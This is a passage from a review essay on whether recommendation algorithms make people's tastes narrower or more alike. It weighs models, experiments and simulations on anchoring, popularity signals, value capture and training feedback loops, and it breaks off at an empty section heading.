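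Two recent papers argue that users can protect themselves. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, show mathematically that people who know a feed is influencing them can limit that influence by consuming less of the feed. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) adds an argument from hedonic adaptation, the tendency to return to a baseline after a temporary change. If tastes work this way, old tastes should return when users cut back on recommendations. Both papers rely on models of how opinions change, and neither strategy helps users who haven't noticed any influence.

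#### Predictable or alike?

Even if Russell is right, people can be predictable without being alike. His example, political extremism, could produce two predictable camps that have less in common than before.

Carroll and colleagues, however, suggest one reason to expect convergence, which is that some preferences are easier to satisfy because more content is available for them. A service with a million pop songs and two hundred sea shanties can keep a pop fan listening for much longer than a shanty fan. This holds for any listener, so optimising for long-term rewards could push everyone towards the genres with the largest supply. Franklin (2022) similarly argues, in a talk on AI and preference change, that if recommenders favour popular items and show people only a narrow selection, users become more alike and more predictable, often without anyone intending it. In both cases, people grow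 alike because the program steers them all towards the same things, not merely because it makes each of them predictable.

### Tests too short for new tastes

A service could also keep people's tastes narrow without changing them. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a consumer has to discover her preferences by trying things, and a provider chooses what she can try. If the options always vary in the same way, she learns little from more experience. Someone who has only seen thrillers with the same actor can't tell whether she likes thrillers or the actor. She may keep choosing them because she has never had the chance to find out what else she would enjoy.

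In that model, the consumer's preferences exist before she discovers them. *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, by the economist Samsun Knight, describes a model he published in 2026, in which liking itself grows with exposure. People may not enjoy an unfamiliar style at first, but they enjoy it more as they learn how to listen to it, until they have heard too much and get bored. A graph of enjoyment against familiarity is therefore an upside-down U.

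Psychologists have found support for this curve. *Ex2Vec* (2023), which describes a music recommender based on their work, says that liking increases with exposure up to a maximum, after which people can tire of the repetition. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) calls the initial rise well established, but adds that experiments designed to control for prior exposure tell us little directly about recommender systems.

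Platforms usually test recommendations for weeks or months, while Knight thinks tastes change over years or decades. Suppose a listener's enjoyment of funk stays at 6 out of 10. Her enjoyment of a new style starts at 3 and rises by half a point for every month of regular listening, up to 9. After a three-month trial she rates the new style 4.5, so the service drops it. If the trial had continued, she would have enjoyed the new style as much as funk after six months and rated it 9 after a year.

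Knight distinguishes two ways to make this mistake. One is myopia: a platform may understand perfectly well how liking grows, but judge its recommendations too soon to benefit. The other is to treat engagement as a fixed sign of quality. Such a platform doesn't realise that people like the favourites partly because it has played them so often, or that they are tired of a song because it has played it too often. Its predictions can still be very accurate, because it goes on creating the conditions under which they hold. (What happens when systems retrain on choices they have influenced is a larger subject.)

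*Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026) describes a result that Knight calls straddling. The platform plays a good item until people are sick of it, and plays a poor one just often enough to confirm that it is poor. It never gets evidence that people would enjoy the good item again after a rest. In the long run, a platform that treats engagement as if it were quality stops trying unfamiliar material altogether.

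#### Why randomness helps

If the platform in our example predicts enjoyment perfectly, it always recommends funk, at 6, over the new style, at 3, so the listener never hears the new style and never learns to like it. If its predictions contain random errors, it will occasionally recommend the new style. Each such mistake makes her a little more familiar with it, and after enough of them she may come to enjoy it more than funk. The mistakes also give her a break from funk, which matters if she has begun to tire of it. But if the errors are too large, the recommendations are little better than chance and she hears a lot of music she will never like. Knight therefore finds that a moderate amount of error is best for listeners.

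A platform could introduce new music deliberately instead of relying on random error, which is a crude way to do it. In the model in *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024), a platform displays several items at once, so it can put a risky item that a few people might love next to safe, popular ones. Users then find more that they value, and the platform loses little engagement. Companies may also have a commercial reason to do this. Zielnicki and colleagues note that people whose consumption is more diverse tend to stay with a service for longer, though the correlation doesn't show that variety keeps them there.

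Knight proved his results mathematically and checked them with 1,000 simulated trials, but he used no data from listeners. His main example is hip-hop, which began at parties in the Bronx in the 1970s and took about two decades to become the top-selling music in America. He argues that a recommendation algorithm would have tested it on fans of disco and funk and stopped promoting it because engagement was low. But by his own account, radio stations with human programmers were also reluctant to play hip-hop for years. It grew through parties and records that the stations didn't control, and an algorithm wouldn't have stopped those either. The example would be stronger if streaming had since replaced most other ways of finding music.

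Knight also notes that in 2025, for the first time since 2011, no superhero film took more than $700 million worldwide, which he attributes to overexposure. The drop fits the model, but a run of bad films could also explain it.

#### Longer tests

Knight recommends that platforms judge their recommendations over longer periods and track how their choices affect people's tastes. Russell's argument would suggest almost the opposite. A program with long-term rewards and a good model of how tastes change could gradually introduce a listener to hip-hop, but it could also move her towards whatever is easiest to supply.

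Both programs change her preferences, so that can't be the difference between them. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that it matters whether users consent to the change. Someone who asks a service to teach her to enjoy opera wants her taste to change, and a program that preserved it would fail her. The paper proposes that recommenders learn such meta-preferences, which are preferences about what one's preferences should be. But people can't ask to be taught to like a style they have never heard of, and most Americans in 1978 had never heard of hip-hop.

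#### Narrower or alike?

Knight's model mainly predicts that each listener's taste will narrow. If everyone grew up on disco and funk, they would all stick with them, but their tastes would be alike because they started alike. A country fan and a salsa fan would each stay with what they knew and remain as different as before. Both would, however, miss new styles that failed their tests everywhere, since those styles would win few fans. The model therefore better explains why tastes might stop changing than why they might converge.

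It also doesn't imply that standard substitutes replace unique objects. According to Dolan, Knight became interested in the problem after Spotify recommended songs he loved and then kept recommending them until he couldn't stand them. Spotify was still offering him those particular songs rather than substitutes for them.

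## Do platforms change what people want, or only what they choose?

Russell and Knight both suppose that recommendations can change a person's tastes. We can't tell whether this happens from records of what people watched or played, because choices can change while tastes stay the same. For example, a canteen might sell more apple pie after moving it from the back counter to the till, even if its customers like pie no more than before.

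Some of the extra buyers may not have noticed the pie before. Others may have taken its new position as a sign that it was good. Neither group's tastes need have changed. But a diner who eats the pie for a month and ends up enjoying it more than she used to has changed her tastes. The canteen's sales would look the same in all three cases, so researchers need to measure something besides sales, such as what people expect of an item, how much they like it, or what they would pay for it.

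### Noticing a film and expecting to like it

MovieLens is a free, non-commercial website that predicts how many stars each user would give a film. Users watch the films elsewhere and come back to rate them. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (2022), Aridor, Kluver and colleagues used the site to separate the effect of noticing a film from the effect of learning something about it.

The researchers followed 1,006 users for up to six months. For each user, they took the 750 unwatched films with the highest predicted ratings and randomly divided them into three groups of 250 with similar predicted ratings. Films in one group could appear among the user's recommendations. Films in another appeared only in a survey, which asked the user to guess what rating she would give them. The survey drew her attention to a film without recommending it. The last group was a control.

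The researchers then compared matched sets of three films in which at least one had come up in the survey or the recommendations. Users watched about 1.2% of the control films, 1.4% of the survey films and 3.2% of the films in the recommendation group. On a looser measure of watching, the figures for the survey and recommendation groups were 2.3% and 3.6%. On both measures, recommending a film did more than make people aware of it.

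The survey also asked users how sure they were of their guesses. They were more likely to watch a film if they expected to like it, and less likely if they were unsure. On average, a recommendation changed neither their expectations nor their certainty. For the least certain users, the results imply that expectations moved closer to the site's prediction, but only by about a twentieth of a star. The true effect may be larger, because this comparison excludes anyone who watched a film straight away because it was recommended. Recommendations also raised the chance that a user opened a film's details page from 1.2% to 5.7%, and users who opened it changed their expectations more.

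These are changes in belief. A user may want to see *Lady Bird* because the site predicts that she will enjoy it, even though her taste in films hasn't changed. The recommendation has changed what she wants in one sense, as a good newspaper review would. Critics who say that platforms reshape desire usually mean a deeper change. The MovieLens experiment wasn't designed to detect one, since the researchers' model assumes that each film already has a certain value for each person, who discovers it by watching the film.

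### Ratings drawn towards a number

Other researchers have asked whether seeing a prediction affects how much people say they like something they have already tried. In a 2003 experiment, Cosley, Lam and colleagues asked people to rate films for a second time (*Is seeing believing?*). When they saw no prediction, people mostly repeated their earlier ratings. When they saw a "prediction" one point above or below the earlier rating, their new ratings tended to move in the same direction. But they were rating films from memory, and people who can't remember how much they liked a film may well rely on the prediction.

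Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (2011), removed the problem of memory. They had 206 people watch the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rate it immediately afterwards on a five-star scale. Most participants also saw a made-up prediction of their rating, either 1.5 or 4.5 stars. For some, the researchers described the software behind it as "in its early stages of development". The average ratings were:

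| | Prediction of 1.5 | Prediction of 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Shown before the episode | 2.78 | 3.48 |
| Shown after the episode | 2.88 | 3.43 |
| Shown before, from unproven software | 2.83 | 3.08 |

People who saw no prediction gave the episode 3.22. The gap in the top row is about 0.7 standard deviations, which psychologists consider a medium-to-large effect. The gap in the bottom row is small enough to be due to chance.

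In a second experiment, with 197 people, a working recommender picked each person a television programme they hadn't seen. For some of them, the researchers raised or lowered the predicted rating by 1.5 stars. Those who saw a raised prediction rated their programme about half a star higher, relative to the unaltered prediction, than those who saw a lowered one. Seeing the unaltered prediction had no more effect than seeing none. In a third experiment, 61 people rated jokes, and their ratings moved by 0.35 stars for every star the researchers added or took away. The effect in the two television experiments was smaller, at roughly 0.2 stars for every star.

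The predicted rating may have changed how people reported their enjoyment more than the enjoyment itself. Predictions shown after an episode had the same effect as those shown before it, even though they came too late to change how funny the episode was to watch. The effect also depended on whether people trusted the software. This suggests that they treated the prediction as evidence of what their own rating ought to be. The prediction may also have altered their memory of the episode, but we can't tell from the experiment.

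#### Paying more for a song

People might give ratings carelessly because no money is at stake, so the same research group turned to prices. *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* (2018) reports three experiments in which people named a price for digital songs after seeing a predicted rating. According to the group's article for business readers, MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Hidden Side Effects of Recommendation Systems*, the participants were 169 college students, who offered 12–17% more for each additional star. The effect remained when the students had to listen to a song before naming a price.

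The effect was small in money terms. According to the study's supplementary tables, each star the researchers made up added about 2 to 3.5 cents to what a student offered for a song, on a scale from 0 to 99 cents. Students offered 6 to 9 cents more for each extra star in the software's real predictions, which were based on their earlier ratings. Their existing tastes therefore counted for roughly two to four times as much, per star, as the made-up ratings.

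#### Where the pull disappears

Later experiments show when the effect occurs. Adomavicius and his co-authors describe several in a 2022 review, *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*, where "preference pollution" means the influence of a recommendation on the rating someone gives afterwards. They tried seven ways of displaying a predicted rating, and none removed the effect, though graphical displays weakened it. But they found no discernible bias when people saw a list of top recommendations without predicted ratings.

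This limits what we can learn about most platforms from the rating experiments. A Spotify playlist or a TikTok feed doesn't show users a prediction of how many stars they will give the next item. The findings apply better to shops and film sites that display scores.

They also suggest that showing everyone the same average score is more likely to make people's stated opinions alike than showing each person an accurate personal prediction. Suppose that one viewer would give a film 2 stars and another would give it 4, and that a displayed score shifts ratings as strongly as it did with jokes. If a site shows both viewers the average, 3, the first viewer's rating rises to 2.35 and the second's falls to 3.65, so the gap shrinks from 2 stars to 1.3. If the site instead shows each viewer an accurate personal prediction, neither rating changes. Adomavicius and colleagues report that average ratings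 from other users do shift people's ratings about as strongly as personal predictions do.

It is unclear whether any of these effects last. In these experiments, people gave their ratings or named their prices soon after seeing the prediction. According to the 2022 review, little research had examined whether the bias lasted a day, a week or a month. On MovieLens, the small changes in expectations lasted until the user's next survey, on a later day, but a change in how much someone expects to enjoy one film is much narrower than a change in taste.

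### Following the crowd

Many sites show how popular each item is, and this can affect choices too. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts set up a website where 14,341 participants could download free songs they didn't know. The 48 songs were all by new bands. Some participants saw only the songs. The researchers divided the others into separate groups and also showed them how often earlier members of their own group had downloaded each song.

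The download counts made success more unequal and less predictable. A song that happened to get a few early downloads looked popular, which attracted more, so different songs became hits in different groups. The best songs still rarely did badly.

Within each group, people's choices became more concentrated, but the groups didn't all settle on the same songs. Someone who downloaded her group's biggest hit might have picked another song in a different group, which is a reason to doubt that the size of a hit shows how many people wanted that song in particular. But downloads only record choices, so they don't show whether people came to like the hits more or just tried them first.

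In *Songs of a Future Past* (2018), Antenore, Panconesi and Terolli found no such effect when people had the time and a reason to choose carefully. Their 1,107 participants, nearly all of them students at Italian and Albanian universities, came to a computer lab and chose from ten American hits of the 1960s and 70s that hardly any of them knew. Each participant had €1.98 to spend, enough for two songs. Depending on the group, the screen showed star ratings, download counts, a recommendation based on the first purchase, or only the songs.

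None of these signals noticeably changed which songs people bought, although people listened to more music when they could see signs of other users. A song's position on the screen did affect sales. In another group, the songs appeared in a list that showed only three at a time, with the most popular at the top. Sales became more unequal, even though participants could scroll down to see the rest.

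The two experiments differ in several ways, so it is hard to be sure why their results differ. The most likely explanation is the effort of sampling the songs. Few people will listen to 48 unknown songs, and a download count is a quick way to decide where to start. The students in the lab had only ten songs and spent an average of nearly 17 minutes on the task, so they could judge for themselves. If this is right, popularity mainly affects what people try, and it should have the most influence where the catalogue is enormous, as on any streaming service.

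The lab result can be consistent with the price experiments, in which a displayed rating affected what people offered for a song, because an extra cent or two will rarely change which two songs out of ten someone likes best.

### When a score becomes the goal

The evidence so far concerns how people respond to particular films and songs. In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes a more thorough change, in which people come to care about a measure itself. Nguyen tells of a relative who went on a long European holiday with two old friends, looking forward to operas and long dinners. Her friends wore Fitbits, which count steps, and turned down the opera because it involved too few steps. Nguyen writes that "there was no Artbit or Friendbit to compete", so the friends probably favoured steps without ever deciding that they mattered more than art or friendship.

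Nguyen calls this value capture, and defines it by three conditions:

1. Someone has values that are rich, subtle or still taking shape.
2. Their surroundings present an explicit version of those values, typically one that is simplified, standardised or expressed as a number.
3. That version, without any adjustment, comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of their life.

His social media example is someone who joins Twitter to meet people and have fun but ends up caring more about likes and followers. In a 2026 interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy*, he sums up the process as "the simplified version takes over".

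People can be captured by a metric without noticing. An academic may still sincerely say that she cares about truth and understanding, but judge each of her articles by how often it is cited. Nguyen calls this application capture, because the metric changes how she applies her values but not how she describes them. Researchers who surveyed her about her values would therefore not detect it.

Platforms like measures such as likes because they mean the same thing everywhere. Nguyen borrows this point from the historian Theodore Porter, who compares two old ways of measuring land in England. A hide was the amount of land that would support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil, and only people who knew the area could say how big it was. An acre is the same size everywhere, so a distant official can add up acres without knowing anything about the soil, but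 learns much less from them about what the land is worth to the people who live on it.

Nguyen argues that large institutions need measures like the acre, because their staff must compare and combine information from many places. Choosing a better metric therefore won't solve the problem, since any number that works for a whole institution has to leave out what matters only to some of the people in it. In *The Score*, a book for a wider audience published in January 2026, he asks why scoring systems are so fun in games and so deadening in official rankings, according to the University of Utah's page on the book. One difference is that a chess game ends, so its players can stop caring about checkmate, but a follower count continues from day to day.

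#### Why a shared measure would make values alike

Nguyen thinks people do better with values they have adjusted to their own lives. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to move up the standard scale of difficulty, as most beginners do, and was miserable. He enjoyed himself once he began looking for elegant climbs that he could do with control. Some climbers thrive on the scale, while others climb for thrills or the scenery. If everyone measured themselves by the scale, this variety would disappear.

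The same could happen on a platform. Suppose three people post photographs. One is trying to photograph birds in unusual light, another wants to keep in touch with her cousins, and the third is recording a neighbourhood before developers knock it down. If all three come to care mainly about likes, they will judge their photographs by the same standard, and none of them can change what counts as a like.

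They may still take different photographs, because the birdwatcher's followers may reward pictures of kingfishers and the cousins may reward pictures of babies. Their work would converge only if their audiences liked similar things. Rankings have a more direct effect, because a single list can make everyone want the item at the top. Nguyen's main example is the *US News & World Report* ranking of American law schools, which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied. Before it appeared, schools pursued different missions, such as research, corporate law or help for poor communities, and applicants had to ask themselves what they wanted from a legal education. Afterwards, most schools gave up their distinctive missions to improve their rank, and most applicants tried to get into the "best" school.

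Value capture could also turn particular objects into substitutes, because a proxy measure changes why people want them. A student who wants to study at one school because of its legal clinic has a reason to refuse a place elsewhere, but a student who wants the highest-ranked school will switch if another overtakes it. Likewise, someone who posts photographs only for likes should be indifferent between any two that earn the same number.

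This applies more naturally to people who post things than to people who watch or listen. A musician who checks her play counts every morning can make raising them her goal. But users mostly can't see the platform's own proxy measures, such as predicted watch time. Someone who listens to Spotify while cooking never sees the score that put a song in her queue, so she can't adopt it as a goal.

#### What likes do to behaviour

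There is good evidence that likes affect what people do. In a 2021 study of more than a million posts by over 4,000 social media users, Björn Lindström and colleagues found that people posted more often when their posts were getting likes at a faster rate, as theories of learning from reward predict. An experiment with 176 people, on a site made to resemble social media, confirmed that the rate of likes affected how often people posted.

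Also in 2021, William Brady and colleagues studied 7,331 Twitter users and found that those who received more likes and shares for expressing moral outrage were more likely to express it again. Users also matched their outrage to what was normal in their own network. This suggests that feedback can make people more like others in their network without making everyone on a platform alike, since outrage that earns likes in one network may be ignored in another.

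Neither study shows that people came to value likes for their own sake. A comedian who drops jokes that get no laughs is learning from her audience, and may care about comedy as much as ever. Nguyen's theory requires that the number of likes has replaced a richer aim, and researchers can't tell from a record of posts whether it has.

The law school case has a similar weakness. Employers pay attention to the rankings, so an applicant may want a highly ranked school only because it will help her get a job. Nguyen accepts that this is true of some applicants but says most seemed to care about the rankings directly. Espeland and Sauder drew on online discussions among applicants, and someone worried about finding work might well talk about rank as obsessively as someone who values it for itself. A better example is the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality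 of life. Its creators warned at length that it was a gross oversimplification, and no reward depended on it. Governments became intensely interested in their positions anyway, according to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, whose work Nguyen cites. Perhaps they wanted the prestige, but prestige that comes only from a ranking is close to what Nguyen has in mind.

#### Using a metric knowingly

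Many people use metrics knowingly. Someone may count steps because "get healthier" is too vague to act on. Nguyen agrees, and doesn't call this value capture as long as the person remains in charge. If after a few months she asks whether the walking has made her feel better, and is ready to give up counting if it hasn't, she is still judging the step count by her own idea of health.

During those months, however, she may behave just like someone whom the device has captured. The difference shows only when pursuing the number no longer serves the original aim, as when her knees begin to hurt. She will rest, while the captured walker will carry on to reach the target. Nguyen says he has heard many people describe buying a Fitbit for their health and finding years later that they had forgotten about everything but the score. He also says research shows that value capture is quite common, but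 the research he cites is mainly about schools, governments and other institutions. How often it happens to app users is still unknown.

Some people buy a Fitbit or use the language app Duolingo hoping to be captured, because they know that points will keep them going when their willpower fails. Nguyen counts this as value capture too, but he doesn't think value capture is always wrong. He compares it to outsourcing, which saves effort but gives a worse fit. A crude goal may be well worth having for someone who would otherwise never exercise.

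Another objection is that shared measures help people cooperate. Grades let a student move between universities whose teachers have never met, and a musician and a concert promoter can agree on a venue faster if both know how many people play her songs. Nguyen recognises these benefits, and adds that a person whose values match a common metric can explain her decisions to almost anyone. But people can get most of the benefits without adopting the measure as a value. He suggests treating metrics as a trade language, which people use to deal with institutions and stop using at home. The musician can quote her play counts to the promoter and still decide for herself which song to finish next.

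## What happens when recommendations are trained on the choices they caused?

A streaming service trains its recommender partly on play counts, the same numbers a musician quotes to a promoter. Suppose a new song does well with a few jazz fans on Monday. On Tuesday the service puts it near the top of the home page for people with similar listening histories, and some of them play it because it is there. The service records those plays in the same way as plays by people who searched for the song. When engineers next retrain the system, the song looks more popular than it did on Monday, so the service shows it to more people on Wednesday.

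Training recommendations on the choices they caused creates a feedback loop. A record of plays doesn't show how much the recommendation influenced each choice. The records also have large gaps. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence recommendations*, note that when users rate items, ratings typically exist for only 1–5% of the possible user-item pairs. The program has to estimate the rest from people with similar records, so a few accidental choices can affect what it shows to many others.

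Platforms rarely let outsiders follow this process for years, so researchers mostly simulate it.

### How an early lead grows

Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, reduced the loop to a shop with two products, white and black. A group of similar customers buys one product at a time. Left alone, each would choose white with probability p. The shop recommends whichever product has sold more so far, and each customer accepts the recommendation with probability r. This gives:

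Chance of a white sale when white leads = p(1 − r) + r

Chance of a white sale when black leads = p(1 − r)

Suppose p is 0.7 and r is 0.5. The chance of a white sale is then 0.85 when white leads and 0.35 when black leads. Sales start level, so the first few purchases strongly affect which product eventually takes a lead that it never loses. White takes that lead in 73% of cases, and its share settles at 85%. Black takes it in the other 27%, and its share settles at 65%.

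The customers are the same in both cases, and without recommendations, 70% of their purchases would be white. But anyone who looked only at the sales in the second case would conclude that most of them preferred black. The shop's recommender likewise overestimates the preference for black each time it uses the sales record.

Fleder and Hosanagar then simulated 50 consumers and 50 products as points on a map, where people prefer the products closest to them. At first, consumers mostly know the mainstream products and a few near their own position. A recommendation makes them permanently aware of a product and, for the moment, more likely to buy it. One recommender picked whatever was most popular among similar customers. Another did the same but marked down products that were popular with everybody. These are the averages from 1,000 runs:

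| | No recommender | Standard | Popular items marked down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini of all sales | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Products known per person | 5.98 | 6.33 | 6.79 |
| Different products bought per person | 1.67 | 1.47 | 1.83 |

Both recommenders concentrated sales. With the standard one, people knew about more products but bought a narrower range. Only the second produced the diversity paradox in purchases, in which each person buys more kinds of product while total sales become more concentrated. Even with the second recommender, sales became less concentrated in 17% of runs.

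Most of the concentration came from recommendations pushing people to buy the recommended products. When recommendations only made people aware of products, the Gini rose by 1.4% with the standard recommender and fell by 1.4% with the other recommender. The effect also depends on what people would use instead of a recommender. A list of the five best-selling products produced a Gini of 0.85, so a shop that replaced its best-seller list with either recommender would have spread its sales more widely.

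A strong push can also make people accept a worse match. In Fleder and Hosanagar's model, a consumer normally had less than one chance in 10,000 of buying the thirteenth-closest product to them. Recommending that product with the strongest push they illustrate raised the chance to 48%. This resembles substitution, but Fleder and Hosanagar chose the strength of the push themselves, and their model treats each product only as a point on a map, so it can't represent a product that someone finds irreplaceable.

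### More alike but no better served

Some similarity between users is desirable, since two people who love the same films should watch many of the same ones. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) therefore compared several recommenders with an ideal one that was given exactly how much each simulated user would value every item.

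Each of 100 users picked one item per round, based on its position in the list and a good but imperfect estimate of its value. An item in tenth place had to seem about six times as valuable as the item in first place to be chosen over it. New items kept arriving, and nobody consumed the same item twice.

In one version, Chaney and colleagues trained each recommender once, after 50 rounds of data. In the other, they began training after ten rounds and retrained every round. They then paired each user with the most similar user by the recommender's estimates, and measured how much more their choices overlapped than they would have with ideal recommendations.

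When the recommenders were trained only once, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. With repeated training, it kept rising without a corresponding increase in the value users got from what they consumed. Randomly paired users also grew more alike than they would have with ideal recommendations. The users who lost the most value tended to have the most excess overlap with their nearest neighbour, possibly because the recommenders represented unusual tastes badly and gave these users what suited somebody else.

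*T-RECS* (2021), which introduces a general tool for such simulations, repeated the experiment using the published description rather than the original code. It ran each recommender 400 times, compared with ten in the study by Chaney and colleagues. The figures differed somewhat, but repeated training again made users much more alike than a single training did.

This makes a programming error or a lucky run an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show that real users behave like the simulated ones. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) argues that researchers should hold simulations to the standards of experiments, and that existing ones are hard to generalise from because their methods vary and their documentation is poor. *T-RECS* surveys 14 earlier simulations, no two of which used the same set of measures.

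Chaney and colleagues also tried weighting the training data to correct for the recommender's own influence. In a preliminary test, this made users less alike and gave them more value. If the correction works in practice, a company could keep retraining its system without the excess similarity. It would need to record what it recommended as well as what people chose.

### Two simulated years on Amazon and Last.fm

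Barlacchi and colleagues started from real records. They used the purchases of 1,021 American Amazon customers from 2018 to 2020, and the listening of 366 Last.fm users from 2006 to 2008, before Spotify was widely available. They trained eight recommenders on the first months of data and then simulated two more years, day by day. Each simulated person picked as many items on a given day as the real person had. At the end of every month, the researchers retrained the recommenders on the choices made so far. (After the first year, they used only the latest twelve months and the original data.)

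They also varied the adoption rate, the probability that a person picks from the recommender's list of 20 items instead of choosing independently. They tested rates of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, and ran each combination five times.

People make the same number of picks at every adoption rate, so this design rules out the volume effect, in which purchases overlap more only because people buy more.

On Amazon, most of the recommenders concentrated purchases. SpectralCF produced the largest change, raising the collective Gini from 0.71 at zero adoption to 0.95 at full adoption. In one comparison of sample items, coffee purchases were 36% higher at an adoption rate of 0.8 than at 0.2, while purchases of electrical outlets were 86% lower. User similarity more than doubled between zero and full adoption with SpectralCF, BPR and DCN-V2.

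On Last.fm, similarity rose by at most 15%, and it fell slightly with the ItemKNN algorithm. The most popular artists gained almost no new listeners, and their extra plays came from people who already listened to them. The effect on similarity was small, but the paper is inconsistent about its overall direction, since its analysis of changes over time associates higher adoption with slightly lower similarity on Last.fm.

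### Why each person's range narrowed

Barlacchi and colleagues also tracked individual diversity month by month at each adoption rate, and found that it fell throughout the two years in both datasets. They conclude that the gains in individual diversity that earlier studies reported were "illusory", and that the feedback loop gradually narrows what each person consumes.

But they report the fall for all adoption rates, including zero. At zero adoption nobody takes a recommendation, so the recommender can't be what narrows people's choices in that case. Similarly, if patients in a drug trial got worse over two years whether or not they took the drug, we would find the drug's effect by comparing the two groups on the same date.

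When we compare adoption rates in this way, recommendations mostly look harmless or helpful to individual diversity. On Last.fm, people who relied more on recommendations spread their consumption clearly more evenly after two years. On Amazon the differences were small, and with some algorithms people at middling adoption rates had slightly less even consumption than those who took no recommendations. The group's October 2025 study, *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, found that full adoption lowered the individual Gini by 11% to 35%, although it hardly changed for the least active tenth of buyers.

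Diversity fell even without recommendations, partly because of how the simulated people choose for themselves. They pick from a shortlist in which 40% of the items are popular with everyone, 40% are their own past favourites, and 20% are random items they have never tried. The formula for an item's appeal includes its popularity, a bonus for rarity and random noise, but not the person's taste for that kind of item. It also gives popularity more weight as a person's own Gini rises, so people who start to repeat themselves are drawn more strongly to popular items, with or without a recommender.

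The measure itself may be another reason. The individual Gini can fall when a person discovers nothing new, and it can rise as their history gets longer even while they explore. For example, a shopper who has bought coffee and three other things once each has a Gini of 0. Every month for a year, she buys coffee again and one new thing. She has now bought sixteen different things instead of four, but coffee has a count of 13 and everything else a count of 1, so her Gini has risen to 0.40, which means lower diversity by this measure.

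Zero adoption is also an imperfect picture of life without recommenders, because the simulated people began with the habits of real Amazon customers, who had been seeing Amazon's recommendations for years. Calvano and colleagues cite a 2013 estimate that 35% of the pages people visited on Amazon had been recommended by the site, though they warn that such figures may overstate the recommender's influence. If Amazon's recommendations had already narrowed customers' habits, the simulated people would start with those narrower habits at every adoption rate.

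Similarity on Amazon also rose over time at every adoption rate, including zero, so part of the rise wasn't due to recommendations. But it rose more when adoption was higher, and the doubling with three of the algorithms is between zero and full adoption at the same date. Within the simulation, this is good evidence that those recommenders made people's purchases more alike.

These simulations are not evidence that people's tastes became more alike. Fleder and Hosanagar gave each consumer fixed tastes, and Chaney and colleagues set each user's preferences at the start and never changed them. In Barlacchi and colleagues' simulation, people's habits change, but only because the rule for making their shortlists includes whatever they have consumed most.

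### How much of the catalogue people see

Barlacchi and colleagues also report what share of the catalogue each recommender used when they tested it before the simulation began:

| Algorithm | Amazon | Last.fm |
|---|---|---|
| SpectralCF | 2% | 57% |
| DCN-V2 | 4% | 7% |
| BPR | 7% | 14% |
| NGCF | 39% | 16% |
| NeuMF | 41% | 15% |
| DeepFM | 56% | 12% |
| ItemKNN | 61% | 26% |
| SGL | 71% | 19% |

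The top three algorithms in the table are the three that more than doubled similarity on Amazon. SpectralCF drew on only about 25 of the 1,448 Amazon items for all 1,021 people. People who rely entirely on such a recommender can hardly avoid buying the same things. Similarly, on Last.fm, DCN-V2 used the smallest share of the catalogue and produced the largest rise in similarity. Recommending so few items is a simple and plausible cause of the rise, but eight algorithms are too few to rule out others.

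SpectralCF used 2% of one catalogue and 57% of the other, so we can't call an algorithm homogenising without knowing what data it was trained on. Even on Amazon data, the group's two studies got different results. In the October 2025 study, SpectralCF and BPR made users only moderately more alike, but in the February 2026 study they were among the algorithms that made users most alike. Both studies used the same collection of purchases, but the researchers selected customers differently, retuned the algorithms and changed how much past data they used for retraining.

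An accurate algorithm does not necessarily use much of the catalogue. On Amazon, the most accurate algorithm, SGL, also used the largest share, but BPR ranked third in accuracy and used only 7%.

The 2025 study also shows that retraining doesn't necessarily make people more alike. The LightGCN algorithm recommended only the 20 most popular items, and at full adoption it raised user similarity by 110%. NeuMF, the most accurate algorithm tested, lowered similarity by as much as 33%. The researchers retrained both every month, but at an adoption rate of 0.8, LightGCN users grew steadily more alike over the two years while similarity among NeuMF users stayed level. The researchers suspect that how often they retrain an algorithm also matters, but they hadn't yet tested this.

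### Pulled towards the middle

Anwar and colleagues, who distinguish variety between people from variety within each person's consumption, kept the simulated users and items the same and changed only the information that the recommender gave. Their 1,000 users each had a preferred genre, represented by a number, and most preferences lay near 0. Items had a genre and a quality. The value of an item to a user was:

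Value = quality − distance between the user's preference and the item's genre

Suppose a viewer's preference is at 20. A film at 20 of quality 100 is worth 100 to her, and a film at 5 of quality 105 is worth only 90. But she can judge quality and genre only roughly. Far more people have preferences near 5 than near 20, so the second film has more views. If the service shows her the view counts, she may choose the second film by mistake and add another view to its total.

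Over 100 rounds, recommendations based on past consumption moved people's average consumption towards the middle of the scale, and those with unusual tastes moved furthest. People became much more alike. The range of each person's consumption widened for those with unusual tastes and narrowed for those near the middle, so on average it stayed about the same. When the service instead told people the true genre of each item, they stayed closer to their own preferences, became less alike, and each consumed a narrower range.

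The pull towards the middle led people to consume better items, because popularity carries information about quality. But these items suited their personal tastes less well. The gain in quality is a reason not to treat every rise in similarity as a loss.

Anwar and colleagues then designed two recommenders to change the pattern. The first showed how popular an item was compared with others in its genre, so a well-liked film in a small genre could compete with a blockbuster. People still became more alike on average, but each of them consumed a wider range. The second favoured items far from the middle. It made people differ more and widened each person's range, but they got only about as much value as they would have without recommendations. A platform can therefore partly choose which kinds of diversity to increase, although it may have to give up some quality.

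### Sparse data and broad categories

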